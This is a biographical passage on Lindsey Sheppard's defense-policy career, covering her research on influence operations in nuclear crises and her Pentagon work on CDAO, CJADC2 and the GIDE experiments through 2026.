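Sheppard also studied how an enemy could corrupt a leader's information by deceiving people. *Influence and Escalation*, her 2021 report with Rebecca Hersman, Eric Brewer and Maxwell Simon, examines how influence operations, including disinformation, could affect a crisis between nuclear powers. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, funded the work.

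Hersman and colleagues define influence operations loosely as covert, deniable or obscure ways of using and manipulating information. In their account, Russia and China know they would be at a disadvantage in a conventional war with the United States, so they pursue their goals by methods short of conventional force while trying to limit the risk of escalation. The four authors expected influence operations to hamper the United States' response to a crisis and its dealings with allies.

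They worked through eight scenarios, four about Russia and four about China, to see how the tools of influence could make a crisis harder to detect and manage. Scenarios suit a subject with few real cases because they can reveal a path to war that nobody had considered, though they cannot show how likely that path is.

The main finding of Hersman and colleagues was that existing assumptions about the risk of escalation "may not prove sound" when operations reach strategic targets, such as the infrastructure, institutions or elites of the United States and its close allies. An invented case, separate from their eight, shows one reason. During a standoff, a country forges a video of an allied defense minister asking American troops to leave. It wants only to delay reinforcements and thinks secrecy makes the operation safe. But secrecy also hides this limited purpose, so Washington takes the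 video for the opening move of an invasion and puts its forces on alert. The country that forged the video believes nobody has traced it, so it sees the alert as unprovoked.

The joint recommendations are meant to help policymakers identify influence operations and defend against them. Identifying the video as a forgery would only partly help, because Washington might still not know what the forger planned to do next.

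AI has since made such operations cheaper and more precise. Shanahan warns of fabricated recordings of leaders in a crisis and of false messages meant to distort the signs that warning staff watch for. Shaw and colleagues describe how an enemy could use commercial data to identify the people who look after nuclear weapons, then deceive or blackmail them through emails, calls and social media messages that only the target sees.

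## Work in the Department of Defense from 2021

Sheppard probably joined the Department of Defense in late 2021, although no public document gives the date. She was not among the appointees the department swore in on January 20 or listed on February 16, and she did not leave CSIS until later that year. According to her official biography, she worked on the "creation and standup" of CDAO, which the department ordered on December 8, 2021, and completed in June 2022. Work on the creation suggests that she had arrived by December, but most of that description would also fit someone who joined in early 2022.

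Her first known post was special assistant to the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, who had been her program director at CSIS and would have known her writing on AI. No public account says Hicks recruited her. Hicks had been in office since February, according to *New Officials Sworn-In at the Department of Defense* (2021), which also names Radha Iyengar Plumb as Hicks's chief of staff. Plumb later ran CDAO while Sheppard was a deputy director there.

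### The special assistant's portfolio

The deputy secretary manages the department day to day, and special assistants each follow a group of offices on the deputy's behalf. Sheppard's group was "digital modernization and innovation", according to CDAO's biography. It included the offices for research and engineering, for buying and maintaining weapons, for information networks and for AI. It also included the department's operational testers and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons. She was responsible for "ensuring delivery" on several projects, according to the biography, but special assistants do not command these offices. The office heads held the budgets and the legal authority, so her job was probably to coordinate them, settle disputes and bring Hicks the decisions they could not make.

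CDAO was the project closest to her earlier work. The department's previous AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had reported to the chief information officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) recounts how Hicks replaced it with an office that reported directly to her. When the new office reached full operation on June 1, Defense News (2022) reported that it had also absorbed the Defense Digital Service, a data platform called Advana and the chief data officer. A team that wanted to train a model could now find data, programmers and AI specialists under one chief. However, the law still required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer as well.

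The reasoning resembles the 2018 CSIS report's case for an AI ecosystem. CDAO's later adoption strategy included an "AI Hierarchy of Needs", which CDAO said put the precursors of AI first. No public source links that phrase to Sheppard, and by then many people in the department held the same view.

Two other projects in the portfolio concerned funding. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided about $52 billion for U.S. semiconductor manufacturing and related research. Most of it went through the Commerce Department, with $2 billion for defense, so Sheppard's work on carrying out the law can have involved only a fraction of the spending. The Office of Strategic Capital followed in December 2022. Cooper (2022) wrote that it was meant to help developers of critical technologies find long-term financing. A company that needs ten years to bring a new material to market will struggle to attract investors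 who want their money back in five, even if the military badly wants the material.

### CJADC2 and the accelerator

The fourth large project was Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), and it became Sheppard's main work. Command and control covers how commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do and pass on orders. The Army, Navy and Air Force built separate systems for this over decades, and many cannot exchange data. The department began its effort to connect them in 2019, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. "All-domain" refers to land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department added "Combined" in 2023 to show that it fights alongside allies "all the time", in the words of CDAO's deputy chief, Margie Palmieri, quoted in Demarest (2023), *Why 'JADC2'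 needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*.

In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a Navy ship or an Air Force jet detects a target and sends the data for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike. For that to work, the ground unit's software has to read the ship's message correctly, including its formats for positions and times and its names for types of target.

Engineers could write a translator for every pair of systems. With 20 systems, that would take

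$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

translators, and a change to one system could break 19 of them. If all the systems instead exchange data through a shared layer with one agreed format, engineers need only 20 connectors and a change affects one. The cost is political as well as technical. Twenty program offices have to agree on the format and on who may see what, and a fault in the shared layer can affect everybody.

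The Advanced Command and Control Accelerator (AC2A) worked on both sides of this problem. An organization chart from CDAO (2025) shows a "Data Integration Layer," experimentation, and mission applications, which are the programs commanders use on top of the data. In its governance role, AC2A had to get the military services to agree.

In early 2024 Hicks announced a first working version of CJADC2, a "minimum viable capability" that combined applications, integrated data and ways of using them. In Clark (2024), *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability*, she says that CDAO and its partners delivered it in six months and that it was reliable and fast. She would not say where it was or what it was for, citing security, so outsiders cannot judge how much it did. She also repeated a commander's complaint that the next advances were "dead in the water" until Congress approved that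 year's budget.

Sheppard had moved to AC2A by September 19, 2024, when an archived copy of her Potomac Officers Club biography listed her as deputy director. Jock Padgett then led the command and control work. Akin's *CDAO Announces New Leadership Hires* (2024) dates the announcement of his appointment to May 22, 2024. By March 31, 2025, reporters were calling Sheppard director. She therefore probably took over from Padgett in the autumn or winter, around the time the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration. The web address of her official biography still contained Padgett's name, which suggests that CDAO reused his page.

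### How GIDE and GIDE X work

AC2A tested its software in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE). Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the United States, started the series in 2020. CDAO took it over in 2022 and has since held an event about every 90 days.

Sheppard explained the method on March 31, 2025, on a panel about autonomy at the Hudson Institute. Hudson's *Fully Exploiting Autonomous Military Systems* describes the military as slow to adopt autonomy. The published reports of Sheppard's remarks deal instead with data and the people who use it. She announced a new series of smaller experiments, GIDE X, to solve integration problems before each large event. Examples given by the defense reporter Courtney Albon include connecting a sensor's data feed and finding a way to pull readiness data from a platform such as an aircraft.

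Suppose a commander wants one screen that shows where enemy ships are and which of the command's aircraft are fit to fly. The team first lists the connections the screen needs. In a GIDE X event, engineers work on the link to the aircraft maintenance records. They discover that the records update only overnight and identify each aircraft by a number the operations staff do not use, and they fix both faults. At the next full GIDE, staff officers use the whole screen to plan a mission and report what is wrong or missing. The working version then stays on their computers, and the team starts on the next list.

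Solving the small problems first matters because a large event needs all of its connections to work at once. As an invented example, if a demonstration needs ten connections that fail independently, and each has a 90 percent chance of working on the day, the chance that all ten work is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent. In roughly two events out of three, officers would lose time while engineers looked for a fault. If earlier tests raise each chance to 99 percent, all ten work about 90 percent of the time. This difference illustrates why Sheppard wanted to keep the large event for what she called "leave-behind capability".

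She put most emphasis on having officers test the updates "on live networks, on live data", using the networks they work on every day. On a separate test network, engineers can tidy the data and grant everyone access, so software that works there may fail when it has to handle real passwords, missing records and slow links. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that she also wanted development to keep pace with commercial software and stressed working closely with the people who would use the tools.

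Sheppard recalled that the approach was "a big surprise" to a department used to delivering complex systems after years of work. The approach followed her 2019 advice to treat software differently from hardware, and the advice in the 2018 report to let users learn from imperfect early versions.

Sheppard went too far, though, in saying that live testing would "ensure" that a capability stays with its users. Staff officers change jobs every few years, and if nobody pays to maintain a tool or train their successors, it can sit unused on the network. Testing on a live network in peacetime also doesn't show how a tool performs when an enemy is jamming the network.

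### GIDE 13 and the doubts about CJADC2

Within weeks, CDAO tried a partial solution to jamming at GIDE 13, held in April 2025 alongside Project Convergence Capstone 5, a large Army-led exercise. According to an internal CDAO summary described in DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025), the event's main result was the first successful demonstration of the Edge Data Mesh, software for moving data among units whose communications are weak or keep failing.

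The mesh consists of nodes near the troops or sensors, where equipment captures, processes or stores data. Data can travel between nodes by whatever route still works, and a node can hold a message until a link returns. A scout's report may then arrive ten minutes late, whereas in a network with one central hub, a unit that loses its link to the hub is cut off from the network. Because a target may have moved before a late report arrives, the software has to show commanders how old each report is.

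CDAO left some of the nodes in the Pacific for operational use, as Sheppard had said it would with software that worked. The government owns the mesh and gives outside companies a kit for connecting their programs to it, which makes the government less dependent on any one supplier.

CDAO also reported that it had integrated several companies' generative AI tools into existing military work, and that this "significantly accelerates" the handling of complex information. The summary as reported includes no measurement of the gain, and a defense official would not tell DefenseScoop which companies made the tools or what the tools did. The nodes left in the Pacific are stronger evidence because commands there can keep using them, though the number that do is not public.

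GAO, Congress's auditor, took a much less favorable view of the wider effort. On April 8, 2025, eight days after Sheppard spoke, it reported that six years into CJADC2 the services were still pursuing projects "largely in isolation and without clear goals". It expected this approach to deliver capability much more slowly and inefficiently, "if at all", and recommended a guiding framework. According to Stars and Stripes, the department had no comprehensive way to monitor progress or coordinate its investments.

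Sheppard and GAO could both be right. A GIDE event can give a Pacific headquarters a better tool within 90 days, but it cannot make the Navy pay to connect its next radar to that tool. The criticism still concerned AC2A, whose mission included governing CJADC2. But AC2A had little power to enforce an agreement, since the services control most of their own purchases.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later gave a harsher judgment, telling DefenseScoop (2025) that CDAO had lost good people because it "wasn't moving to capability". He had joined the department only that May and acknowledged that he knew the office's earlier history from outside. GIDE and the 2024 delivery are evidence against his claim as a description of AC2A, but the secrecy around the delivery makes it hard to say how strong that evidence is.

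### The departures and the loss of direct access

People had other reasons to leave in 2025. An official quoted in DefenseScoop's spring 2025 article *CDAO's future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* attributed the departures to the administration's workforce reductions as well as personal choice. Those who left Sheppard's unit included Padgett and Matt Strohmeyer, who led GIDE. According to the article, nobody had publicly named their replacements, although reporters had already called Sheppard director in March. CDAO may have given her the job without announcing it.

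On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed CDAO under Michael's research and engineering office. The head of CDAO no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary, which undid part of what Hicks had set up while Sheppard worked for her. The Congressional Research Service called the change "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the force would take it to mean that AI "isn't a priority". CDAO (2025) presented the move as a way to speed up AI across the department, and a defense official promised DefenseScoop that it would add no layers of review.

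The critics could cite the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, as a precedent. It once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said that this had "impeded its influence". Congress later required its director to report directly to the secretary. Michael's side could point to simpler coordination. By 2026, CDAO, the Office of Strategic Capital and the Strategic Capabilities Office were under one chief technology officer, according to slides from the Department of War (2026), the department's secondary name since September 2025. Sheppard had dealt with all three organizations while working in Hicks's office.

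AI stayed on the department's agenda, whatever the effect on CDAO's standing. A January 2026 strategy gave the office seven "pace-setting projects". One, Agent Network, aims to put AI agents into command and control systems such as the Maven Smart System, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). CDAO says the project's scope runs from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

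### Maven and the new name

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is now the department's main AI platform for command and control. It combines intelligence with a picture of the battlefield. In 2026 the department's leaders ordered CDAO to turn it into a formal program of record, which would give it a settled place in the budget. Steady funding could help with the problem that GIDE alone cannot solve, because users could plan around the system. The change also makes the department more dependent on one company, a dependence the government-owned mesh was meant to avoid.

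Leadership remained unstable. CDAO chief Douglas Matty left in December 2025 to work on missile defense. His successor, Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, was the office's fourth permanent chief in about four years. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported in August that Colonel Molly Solsbury had taken charge of the Maven Smart System, and that some sources questioned the system's early impact on command and control. By late November Solsbury had left, according to an anonymous source in Vincent (2026), *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The Pentagon would not confirm who had replaced her.

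By then the department had renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the department announced the office's new name on November 13, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Existing programs continued. Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that some experts found the term more aspirational than accurate. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and the order did not require that such a system exist.

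### Sheppard's present position

The latest evidence that Sheppard was director is a copy of her official biography archived in January 2026. The page uses the name Department of War, so someone had edited it after September 2025. But it also says she had been special assistant to the "Deputy Secretary of War", a title that did not exist when she held the post. The edit looks like an automatic word replacement, so it is weak evidence that anyone checked whether she still had the job.

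Neither she nor AC2A appears in the leadership lists on CDAO's website in June and September 2026. The September version of CDAO's *Leadership* lists Davey Gibian as a deputy chief for the "Warfighter Mission Area" and describes Solsbury's Maven team as a "service-level experimentation support organization". Both roles overlap with AC2A's former work, which the office may have divided between them, though this has not been publicly announced. Since November the website has named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, so nothing can be inferred from the absence of other names.

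The public record does not show whether Sheppard has left the department or taken another post.
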